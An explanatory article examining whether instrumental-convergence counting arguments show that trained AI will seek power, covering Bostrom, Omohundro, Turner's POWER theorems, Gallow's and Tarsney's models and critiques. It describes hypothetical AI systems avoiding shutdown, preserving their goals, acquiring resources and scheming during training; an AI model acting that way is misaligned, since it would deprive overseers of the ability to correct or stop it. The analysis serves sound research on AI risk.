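# The counting-distribution fallacy: inferring an AI's motives from what most goals favour

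## The argument and its missing premise

The counting-distribution fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a trained AI system will probably seek power because most of the goals it could have would make power useful. Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. The conclusion would follow if training produced each kind of goal roughly in proportion to how many possible goals of that kind there are, but the count alone gives no reason to think it does.

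The inference appears in one of the oldest arguments for treating advanced AI as dangerous. Researchers first made that argument before large language models existed, when they could say little about how anyone would build a highly capable AI or what goals it would have. A claim about almost all possible goals seemed useful because it appeared to let them predict an AI's behaviour without knowing its goal. But even if almost all possible goals favour seeking power, it does not follow deductively that a particular AI will seek it. Philosophers and AI researchers still disagree about whether such a claim can make power-seeking reasonable to expect.

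### Final goals, instrumental goals and orthogonality

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal, as a traveller wants a train ticket only to get somewhere. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the reasoning to one example, arguing that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to avoid being turned off, because it plays no chess once it is off.

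In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the name instrumental convergence to the idea that certain instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals. He listed five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Neither he nor Omohundro emphasised the word "power". Later writers adopted it as a heading for the whole list because each entry increases what an agent can do, as Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*.

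Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent system might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If the thesis is true, we cannot assume that a clever enough machine would come to want good things simply by being clever. But the thesis is only about what is possible. It puts no probabilities on goals, and Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not mean any given goal would be practically easy to instil. He also says that an AI devoted to the decimals of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare, but this is a separate engineering claim that the orthogonality thesis does not support.

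### How a network comes to have dispositions

Bostrom wrote of programmers setting an AI's goal, but developers of current systems do not write one in. They train a neural network, which has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that start out random. The training method, gradient descent, changes the parameters slightly after each batch of examples to reduce the network's error. For a language model, the error at first measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of human-written text. Later the developers score its responses, and further adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The finished system's dispositions are the result of all these adjustments. Many different sets of dispositions could fit the same training data equally well, and which of them emerges depends partly on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions rather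 than others. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expect networks to learn goals that consistently correlate with reward, and to favour simple goals, whether or not anyone would want them. Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe early training as teaching a model to simulate many characters and later training as drawing out and refining one of them. On either account, some goals are far more likely to emerge than others.

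### From "useful" to "pursued"

Bostrom's official statement of instrumental convergence infers one claim from another. The first claim is that attaining certain things would make agents more likely to achieve their final goals, across a wide range of goals and situations. Bostrom treats this as "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued" by a wide range of intelligent agents. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit.

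Goal Realization can be true and Goal Pursuit false when pursuing something useful has drawbacks for the agent. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. J. Dmitri Gallow makes the same point about legally acquired wealth in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the odds of failure. He calls Bostrom's step "not a good inference". Some defenders answer that acquiring resources and technology would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes there would be few has already assumed something about the agent's desires.

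The other gap is between goals and agents. Goal Realization is about a space of possible goals, while Goal Pursuit is about agents, and which agents exist depends on what produced them. Bostrom's "many intelligent agents" can be read charitably as many of the agents that could exist. On that reading, his claim is only about possible agents, and only the first gap remains. The second gap matters when someone applies his claim to a system that a particular company is about to train.

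Even if Goal Pursuit were true, it would not be enough for the argument for catastrophe, since most people pursue some money but almost none pursue world domination. Thorstad therefore adds a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that agents would pursue such things far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

### The inference set out as premises

With the steps separated, the inference looks like this:

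1. Under some weighting over goals, most goals favour power.
2. Training produces the AI's final goal as if by a random draw from that weighting.
3. So the AI probably seeks power.

A weighting over goals, which mathematicians call a measure, is a rule for how much each possible goal counts towards "most goals". Premise (1) needs one because there are infinitely many possible goals, and "most" of an infinite collection has no meaning without a rule for weighing its members. A goal favours power if an agent with that goal would have good reason, all things considered, to seek power. Much of the technical work on this subject, including a family of power-seeking theorems, concerns premise (1).

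Premise (2) often goes unstated, but Gallow states it and grants it for the sake of argument. He supposes that an AI's desires, absent careful planning, are like a random sample from all possible desires, and asks what would follow. Before granting this, he notes a fair worry that an AI trained for some task is more likely to end up wanting to do that task than to have any of the countless other possible desires. Tarsney also uses randomly generated goals, and says explicitly that they represent an observer's ignorance of what the agent wants.

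Premise (1) alone does not imply the conclusion. Two laboratories could use different training methods, one that almost always produces systems with no use for power and another that almost always produces systems that seek it. Premise (1) would be equally true in both laboratories, because the space of possible goals is the same, but the conclusion would be true only in the second.

Thorstad gives a human example. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values the outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign those four values to the four outcomes, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value. It does not follow that he was lucky to end up preferring to help. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion of assignments that favour a crime without making him more dangerous, because the number of available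 crimes played no part in how he came by his values.

### The probability of power-seeking

What premise (2) supplies is easiest to see in a formula. Write T(g) for the probability that a given training process yields an AI with goal g. These probabilities together are the training distribution of goals, which is a different thing from the distribution of the data in the training set. Write s(g) for the probability that an agent with goal g seeks power. Then, adding up over all the goals,

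P(the AI seeks power) = Σ T(g) × s(g).

This is ordinary probability theory and assumes nothing about AI, provided the list of goals covers every case (having no goal can be one of the entries) and no system fits two entries. Arguing from the count means using the weighting w(g) instead of T(g), which produces an error of Σ [w(g) − T(g)] × s(g).

The factor s(g) needs evidence of its own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists three sets of conditions for it in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* The AI's behaviour has to come from planning that takes the benefits of power into account. Some part of its motivation has to concern consequences far enough ahead for power to be won and used. And the AI has to prefer seeking power to its best alternative overall, given the chance of failure and anything it would dislike doing along the way. Carlsmith thinks developers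 will build systems that meet the planning and motivation conditions, or come close, because useful autonomous assistants need those traits. He finds it much less clear that the incentives would favour seeking power. An exception is an AI that could take over the world easily and by many routes. It would be unlikely to fail and could pick a route it did not mind, so even a modest use for power might be enough reason to seek it.

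Now take a world with only ten possible goals. Nine of them favour power, and for simplicity an agent with any of those nine always seeks it, while an agent with the tenth never does. With equal weights each goal has probability 0.1, and the sum is

9 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Suppose instead that the training process yields the tenth goal 95% of the time. The other nine goals share the remaining 5%, in any proportions, and the sum becomes

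0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05.

It is still true that nine goals in ten favour power. The count has overstated the probability eighteenfold.

Counting goals can hide danger as well as exaggerate it. Suppose only one goal in ten favours power, but training yields that goal 95% of the time. Weighting all goals equally gives a 0.1 probability of power-seeking, when the actual probability is 0.95. Such a case is plausible because, as Ngo and colleagues observe, many real-world tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training on them could consistently reinforce resource acquisition as a goal, however small its share of all conceivable goals. Rejecting the counting inference therefore does not show that trained systems are safe.

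Premise (2) is also stronger than the conclusion requires. Training can strongly favour some goals and the count can still give the right figure, so long as training gives the power-favouring goals the same total probability as the weighting does. Defenders of counting can take this further. In the earlier example, where nine goals in ten favour power, suppose an observer knows that training yields one particular goal 95% of the time, with the rest spread evenly, but doesn't know which goal that is. If the observer considers each of the ten equally likely to be the favourite, the probability of power-seeking is again 0.9. This is a weighted average of the two probabilities the real process could give, about 0.99 and 0.05. So a count might be a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing about how training relates to power. It is harder to say whether anyone is that ignorant about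 real training, and whether ignorance justifies equal probabilities in the first place.

### The name, and what people actually argue

"Counting-distribution fallacy" is a descriptive label, and the literature mostly uses the term "counting arguments". In the general pattern given by the forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a space contains many more Xs than Ys, so we are much more likely to get Xs unless we have a strong reason to expect Ys. This is more modest than the three-line version above, since it offers a default that evidence about training could overturn. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, attacks such reasoning mainly as applied to scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training to gain power later for goals its developers did not intend.

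Many people who cite instrumental convergence rely on more than a count of the goals that favour seeking power. Tarsney sets out the further premises needed to get from convergence to catastrophic risk. One is that it is hard to align an AI with a chosen set of values, or at least hard to be sure before deployment that alignment has succeeded. If so, a default tendency towards power means that developers should not be extremely confident that they have trained the tendency out. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the full argument deserves, because he thinks it is unclear whether alignment will be hard.

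Ngo and colleagues add a premise about T(g). They argue that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking, because an AI that had long-term goals and understood its own situation could see that high reward makes people more likely to deploy it and makes gradient descent less likely to change its goals. It would then behave well to serve those goals, and the reward would strengthen them. If this argument is right, training itself favours goals that motivate power-seeking, regardless of how many of the possible goals motivate it.

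In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reports another version of the argument. Developers train a model on many different tasks, gaining power helps with many of them, and so the model may "generalize the lesson" and seek power in the real world. Amodei thinks people mistake this for proof when it "masks many hidden assumptions", among them that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. He still regards misaligned AI as a real risk, but he objects to calling it inevitable, or even probable, from first principles.

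Bostrom named three ways to predict what an AI would do: from what its designers wanted, if they were competent to build it in; from the human mind it was copied from, if it was copied from one; and from convergent instrumental goals. He recommended the third when we lack detailed knowledge of the AI's final goals.

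## How the theorems count goals

Premise (1), that most goals favour power, is the part of the inference that mathematics can settle, at least for simple environments. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and Thorstad notes that most later power-seeking theorems build on their model. They first had to define "power" and "most goals" exactly.

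### The setting

Their model is a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of an environment in reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. It has a finite set of actions and a finite set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and the action.

A very small environment of this kind shows how the theorems work. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it enters a shutdown state, Off, which it can never leave. If it goes right, it enters a room with three doors, which lead to states A, B and C. It can never leave those states either.

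A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "go right, then take the door to B". A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects for every step it spends there. The discount rate, γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t. If γ = 1/2, a reward one step away counts for half and one two steps away for a quarter. As γ approaches 1, the total discounted reward depends almost entirely on where the agent ends up. A policy is optimal for a given reward function and discount rate if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

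In this model, the reward function represents a final goal, and an optimal policy represents a highly intelligent agent. Turner and colleagues describe the environment without a reward function, then ask how optimal behaviour changes as they vary the reward function.

### Power as an average over goals

They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. E is the average over reward functions, weighted by a chosen probability distribution.

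V\* measures how well placed the agent is to achieve the goal set by one reward function, so averaging it over many reward functions measures how well placed the agent is to achieve goals in general. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can no longer affect that reward. The weights on future steps, γ, γ², γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The fraction at the front is the inverse of this sum, so multiplying by it keeps the result finite and turns the total into an average reward per step.

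Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in Off has no choices left and gets 1/2 on average, so Off has a POWER of 1/2. An agent in the room can pick the best of three end states. The highest of three such numbers averages 3/4, so the room has a POWER of 3/4. An action counts as more power-seeking than another if it leads to states whose POWER is at least as high on average, so going right is the power-seeking choice.

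This is a stricter sense of power than the everyday one. The formula doesn't refer to resources or to control over other people. POWER also depends on the chosen distribution. Turner and colleagues point out that if all the probability goes to a reward function that rewards only the shutdown state, the shutdown state has the most POWER. They therefore needed a way to say that the room "usually" has more POWER than Off without relying on any single distribution.

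### What "most" means

Their solution was to take any reward function and reassign its numbers among the states in every possible way. Mathematicians call the resulting collection of reward functions an orbit. In the theorems, "most reward functions favour one action over another" means that in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit, in which the first action always wins or ties.

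In the example, the four end states have the rewards 10, 6, 3 and 1 in some order. The fork and the room have rewards too, but a single step there makes no difference to a long-run average, so only the end state matters. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the four rewards. Shutdown is the best choice only when Off gets the 10, which leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign the rest. In the other 18, or three quarters of the permutations, the 10 is behind one of the doors and the agent does best to stay on.

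The same answer comes from pairing cases off. Start with any assignment that favours shutdown, and swap Off's reward with that of each of the other end states in turn:

| Assignment | Off | A | B | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Shut down |
| Swap Off and A | 6 | 10 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| Swap Off and B | 3 | 6 | 10 | 1 | Stay on |
| Swap Off and C | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Stay on |

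Each of the six assignments that favour shutdown produces three that favour staying on, and no two of the resulting eighteen are the same.

The proportion depends on the agent's patience. An agent with γ = 0 looks one step ahead and compares the reward for Off with the reward for the room. If the shuffle also includes the room's reward, half of the resulting reward functions favour shutdown and half favour staying on. The proportion also depends on how one divides the world into states, and Thorstad's Dreamland example uses this to reverse which option most reward functions favour.

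The result holds in every orbit, so it doesn't matter how much weight each orbit gets, but every member within an orbit counts equally. If a probability distribution treats all states alike, as the independent random rewards above do, shuffling it changes nothing. The favoured action is then at least as likely to be optimal as the alternative under that distribution itself, not just under most of its shuffled versions. Tarsney's more general theorems use the same kind of symmetry. If a distribution favours some states over others, the theorems imply only that most of its shuffled versions favour keeping options open, and the original may not be one of them.

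Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they count each member of an orbit once, although designers may be more likely to specify some members than others. Thorstad illustrates the problem with his example of the old lady crossing the street, and calls facts about permutations "motivationally inert".

### The two main results

Both results compare sets of possible futures. Each policy has a record of how much discounted time the agent would spend in each state if it followed that policy. The set of records for all policies available from a state represents the agent's options there. One set contains a relabelled copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every record in the second set into a record in the first.

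The first result is that states with more options tend to have more POWER. If the futures available from one state contain a relabelled copy of the futures available from another, then at every discount rate the first state has at least as much POWER as the second under most distributions over reward functions. ("Most" has the same meaning as before, with whole distributions shuffled in place of single reward functions.)

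The second is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose the futures that follow a first action contain a relabelled copy of those that follow a second, and the agent can reach the two regions only by taking those actions. Then at every discount rate, the first action is optimal for at least as many members of every orbit as the second. If the first action's futures also include a worthwhile one that the copy leaves out, then for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1, the first action is optimal for strictly more members of at least one orbit.

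The proofs pair cases as the table does. The relabelling turns each reward function that favours the smaller set of options into one that favours the larger set, and it never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Therefore, at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

Exact copies are hard to find, and even the fork does not contain one. An agent that goes left reaches its end state after one step, but an agent that goes right first spends a step in the room, so no swap of labels makes the two records match. If the agent could also stay in the room forever, swapping Off with the room would produce the required copy.

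For this reason Turner and colleagues also proved versions for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. These versions need a copy only of the ways the agent can end up, and they apply to the fork as it stands. So such agents tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay for ever. This is as true of A as of Off, since A is also the best end state in only 6 of the 24 permutations. Shutdown differs in that the agent cannot leave it. A robot can pass through an idle spot on its way somewhere else, but to end up anywhere other than Off it has to avoid Off entirely.

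Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but replacing the score with arbitrary reward functions. If a ghost is about to catch the player from the left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of endings open. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, although most of them don't resemble the game's real score.

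The action that leads to more POWER is not always the one more likely to be optimal. In one environment in the paper's appendix, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Yet going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3. The northern state gives access to more endings, but for most reward functions it is a detour. POWER is an average, so a large advantage under a few reward functions can outweigh a small disadvantage under many, whereas the probability of being optimal counts each reward function once, regardless of the size of the advantage. The second result avoids such cases by requiring that the agent have no other way to reach the two regions.

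### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

In the fork, 18 goals favour avoiding shutdown and 6 favour shutdown, but the 2021 theorems guarantee only that the goals favouring shutdown are not in the majority. Turner and colleagues left open whether having many relabelled copies would guarantee a larger majority against shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that it does in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, and they dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal.

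The theorems apply to any procedure that takes in a setting, such as a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and returns the probability that the agent brings about each outcome. With the outcomes divided into a small set and a large one, the procedure is retargetable from the small set to the large if a single permutation turns every setting that favours the small set into one that favours the large set. If n permutations do this and no two ever produce the same new setting, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour the large set as favour the small one. The fork has three such permutations, the three swaps in the table, so the majority is at least 3 to 1. With 500 doors it would be at least 500 to 1.

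The argument holds even if the agent chooses badly, because it requires only that changing the setting changes the choice in a corresponding way. An agent that always picked the worst end state would also stay on in 18 of the 24 permutations, because Off has the lowest reward in only six. Turner and Tadepalli show that the result holds for agents that choose better options more often than worse ones, for agents that take the best of a few random options, and for any other rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options.

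They also cover agents that settle for a good-enough plan. This matters because limiting how hard an AI optimises might seem an obvious way to make it less inclined to seek power. They define a satisficer as an agent that picks at random among all the options that meet some threshold. With the rewards 10, 6, 3 and 1, the 24 permutations divide as follows:

| Threshold | End states that meet it | Shutdown more likely | Equally likely | Staying on more likely |
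|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

With a threshold of 5, for example, two end states are good enough. If Off is one of them, the agent is equally likely to shut down or stay on. Otherwise, it always stays on. Averaged over all 24 permutations, the probability of shutdown is one quarter at every threshold, because the agent is choosing among four end states and three of them lie beyond the room.

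The satisficer picks an outcome at random and then acts competently to bring it about, unlike an agent that acts at random from moment to moment. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two to a driver who heads for a randomly chosen destination and one who turns the steering wheel at random.

Some procedures are not retargetable, such as the paper's example of a "stubborn" one that makes the same choice whatever the setting. If that choice is to shut down, changing the utility function will not keep the agent running, and the theorem does not apply.

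### Training as a retargetable procedure

The setting can also be the reward function that developers use in training. The procedure is then the whole training process, and the outcome is what the trained system does. Turner and Tadepalli prove a small result of this kind for an agent that learns the rewards of five opening moves by trying them. For any one move, at least four times as many reward settings lead the agent to learn to prefer one of the other moves as lead it to learn to prefer that one.

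*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* argues more loosely about *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects items from a series of dangerous rooms. Suppose the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end, with a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. If a training method explores far enough to find the sword, it will produce a player that stays in the first room only when the key is worth more. Swapping the two values then produces a player that leaves. DQN, a reinforcement learning method from 2015, never leaves the first room under any reward of this kind, so changing the reward cannot retarget it.

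They conclude from such cases that better training methods tend to be more retargetable, since a method is useful largely because developers can apply it to many tasks. They then suggest, and label as speculation, that different rewards would give a highly capable system different internal goals. If so, most settings of the reward function would produce systems that tend to seek power.

### What the theorems leave out

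The 2021 results assume a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, a policy that is exactly optimal, and relabelled copies that match exactly. Turner and colleagues note that real tasks seldom meet the first two conditions and that irregular randomness can prevent the exact matching, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise. They prove that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in many such environments. They only conjecture that those agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER would disempower others.

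Those results don't involve learning, because they describe optimal policies whether or not any training method could find them. The 2022 paper does allow for training, but treats it only as a process that turns a reward function into behaviour. Its general theorem has no term for the training data, the network's design or the inductive bias of gradient descent. All of these could affect whether a given process is retargetable, which has to be shown before the theorem can be applied. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add an explicit assumption about which goals training leaves possible.

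Neither paper gives the probability that a real system has any particular reward function or goal. In the notation of the previous section, the theorems help with w(g), the weighting, but not with T(g), the training distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under their conditions, but that "we have prior information: AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function". They add that it may still be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Both papers state that their results do not prove that future AI systems will seek power.

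Later writers have not always distinguished the two claims. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, cites the theorems to support its statement that power-seeking "is not a hypothesis about future superintelligences". It also describes the tendencies as "not facts about any fixed agent", which more accurately describes what Turner and his co-authors proved.

### Turner's verdict on his own theorems

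Turner came to think the theorems had little bearing on real AI. In a memo about arguments for existential risk, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and gave these two papers as examples.

One of Turner's reasons is that the theorems treat a reward function as the agent's goal. In modern reinforcement learning, he argues, reward is a number that controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network's parameters. A network trained this way need not care about reward at all, so we can't infer what it wants from which policies would maximise a reward function. Turner says the mistaken picture of reward led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He had already raised the problem in a footnote to the 2022 paper. A later revision of the 2021 paper also states in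 a footnote the assumption that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, which is sometimes roughly true, as in chess with a reward for winning, and sometimes not.

His other reason is that one cannot count how many functions have some property and conclude that gradient descent will probably produce a function with that property. His remark about irrelevant arguments is a footnote to the passage where he makes this point. The memo mainly argues against the expectation that ordinary language-model training will produce scheming. Turner says he is not arguing that alignment is easy, and he still worries about people deliberately turning models into agents and giving them large-scale projects.

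The objection about reward is stronger against the 2021 paper than against its successor, because a training process can be retargetable without producing a system that wants reward. Changing the reward only has to change what the system does. The objection about counting applies to both papers, because both count reward functions or settings without accounting for how likely each one is. It would still be useful to know that a real training process was retargetable, because the wrong choice of reward could then produce a system that seeks power. That would not show how likely developers are to make that choice.

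## Whether most goals do favour power

Turner and his co-authors showed that most goals favour keeping options open, but only in particular kinds of environment and in a special sense of "most". Gallow and Tarsney have since tested the claim in more general settings. Both assume that an AI's goals are random, which grants premise (2), so they test only premise (1). Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence is partly true but mostly false. Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in several precise senses, but that this may not help much in predicting what agents will do. Their conclusions differ largely because their models allow agents to care about different things.

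### Gallow's random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires nobody knows. A "world" is a complete possible history, and each world has a number that is higher the better it satisfies Sia's desires. Gallow counts the desires as randomly sampled if our probabilities for these numbers meet three conditions. First, the expected number is the same for every world. Second, each world's number is equally likely to be above or below that expectation by any given amount. Third, learning the number for one world doesn't change our probabilities for the number of any other.

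Because a world includes everything Sia does, two different choices never lead to the same world. Gallow wants this because a real agent may care about the choice itself. If Sia's strongest desire is to calculate the digits of pi, it might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to repurpose humanity's atoms.

He then proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one option to another as the reverse. If the only options are to seek power or not to, each is equally likely to be chosen. With three or more options the probabilities can differ, but each of n options has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ probability of being chosen, which is 25% for three options and 12.5% for four.

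Random desires do still make some choices more likely than others, and Gallow finds three such biases. One is towards choices that leave less to chance. To derive it he adds the assumption that Sia's numbers for all worlds follow the same bell curve. The expected utility of an option is the average of Sia's numbers for the worlds it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. An average of many independent numbers tends to land near the middle, so an option with many possible results is seldom the best one available, or the worst. An option with a certain result varies more. If a single world's number has a standard deviation of σ, the expected utility of an option has a standard deviation of

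σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …),

where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. This is σ for a certain result, about 0.71σ for a coin toss between two worlds and 0.5σ for an even chance of four. The effect on Sia's choices can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three options, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%, when an equal split would give 33% each.

Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it will soon choose between two prizes, a and b, but can first change its desires so that it is certain to choose a. If it keeps its desires, it can have whichever it prefers of two worlds, "keep and get a" or "keep and get b". If it changes them, it gets "change and get a". If the value Sia places on each world is drawn from the same bell curve, each is equally likely to be its favourite, so it keeps its desires two times in three.

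The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. In one example, Sia is offered five prizes, one a day. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Under the same assumptions, the first prize is Sia's favourite one time in five, so Sia waits on the first day with a probability of 80%. The fork in the previous section had the same pattern, since three of its four end states lay beyond the room.

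### Why Gallow denies that catastrophe is the default

A bias in this sense makes a choice more likely than some alternatives, but the choice can still be unlikely. Gallow compares it to asking someone for a number between one and a billion. People like round numbers, so 500,000,000 is a more likely answer than 456,034, but neither is at all likely.

The biases don't match Bostrom's list either, apart from the preservation of desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or better reasoning. If the results of new technology are hard to foresee, the bias against leaving things to chance counts against pursuing it. Even the bias towards more choices can endanger survival. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice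 again. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so a Sia that settles on a complete plan at the start will probably play.

It is also unclear whether the biases favour eliminating humanity. A future without people might be more predictable, but a plan to eliminate them could depend on how they fought back, which is hard to predict. People might threaten Sia's future choices, but they could also give Sia more choices to make. They might try to change Sia's desires, or help to satisfy them. Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. He doesn't claim to have shown that such a machine would be safe. He assigns no probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, because he knows of no natural way to do so.

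### Gaining power now to use later

When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* for comment, one reader objected that his model leaves out the main point of instrumental convergence, that an agent can improve its position now and use that position later. The reader gave the example of an environment with a million steps, where an agent could gain technology or resources early and use them to control more of the world later. The reader expected most agents with random goals to do this.

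Gallow replied that he had no idea what Sia would do in this case. More plans may begin by gaining power, which would make Sia more likely to choose one, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He was confident only that if Sia settles on a complete plan at the start, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans.

The reader answered that this is the wrong comparison, because the question was how often the best of all the available plans begins by improving technology. One plan might make a million small changes to the world, while another first improves technology and then makes 999,999 changes, each ten times as large. Sia is equally likely to prefer either plan. But even if any two plans are evenly matched, the best of all the plans could almost always begin by improving technology. The reader also proposed a simpler version that removes both of the effects Gallow had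 mentioned, in which the result of every action is certain and improving technology doesn't change the number of available actions.

In that version, the result depends on Gallow's assumption that the values Sia assigns to different worlds are independent. If they are, and all follow the same bell curve, every plan has the same chance of being best. No more plans begin with improving technology than with any other first step, so technology has no advantage. The result changes if Sia values similar worlds similarly. Suppose an agent has ten turns to travel along a road and wants only to finish as near as possible to a certain point, which is equally likely to be anywhere within 100 miles in either direction. On foot, the agent can cover up to one mile a turn. If it spends the first turn fetching a car, it can cover up to ten miles in each of the other nine. It can reach 10% of the possible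 points on foot and 90% with the car, which also gets it closer to the rest. Fetching the car is better for the 90% of points beyond walking range and no worse for the others.

Other readers of the draft criticised the independence assumption directly, arguing that we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. This seems right for most goals that anyone can describe. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, will value a world with a million of them almost exactly as much as a world with a million and one. Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural way he could find to spread probabilities over unknown desires, and that his critics should say which alternative makes power-seeking likely.

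### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions about the probabilities. His agents move through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events. Each path through the tree ends in one of a finite number of outcomes (at least three). A strategy for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and this set of probabilities is called a lottery. The agents maximise expected utility, which means they always pick the option with the highest probability-weighted value by their own goals. They break ties at random.

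A random agent is one whose utilities come from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change the probability of an assignment. Every region of possible utility functions has nonzero probability. And the agent is certain to prefer some outcomes to others, since otherwise it would have no goals. Tarsney doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent.

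He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence for a choice between two situations, one of which gives more power than the other. Power is weakly convergent if every random agent is at least as likely to choose the situation with more power as the other, strictly convergent if every random agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if every random agent chooses it with probability 1. "Every" here covers all the distributions that meet the three conditions.

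An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes "wider" precise in four ways:

| Kind of power | Situation X gives more power than Y if | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | Strict |
| Interiority | X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries, and others too | Weak |
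| Permuted interiority | X extends a relabelled copy of Y's range in every direction | Strict |

If the lotteries available in X include all those available in Y, an agent in X can do anything it could have done in Y. It therefore never loses by choosing X, and for some utility functions the extra lotteries are better. If Y's lotteries all lie in the interior of X's set, the agent always gains, because it can take whichever lottery it would have picked in Y and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

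Permuted inclusion, much like Turner's permutation method, drops the requirement that X and Y offer the same outcomes, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of the two from going down, so going down gives more power. But the odds of an agent going up or down are even, because an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up and an agent with the opposite preference goes down.

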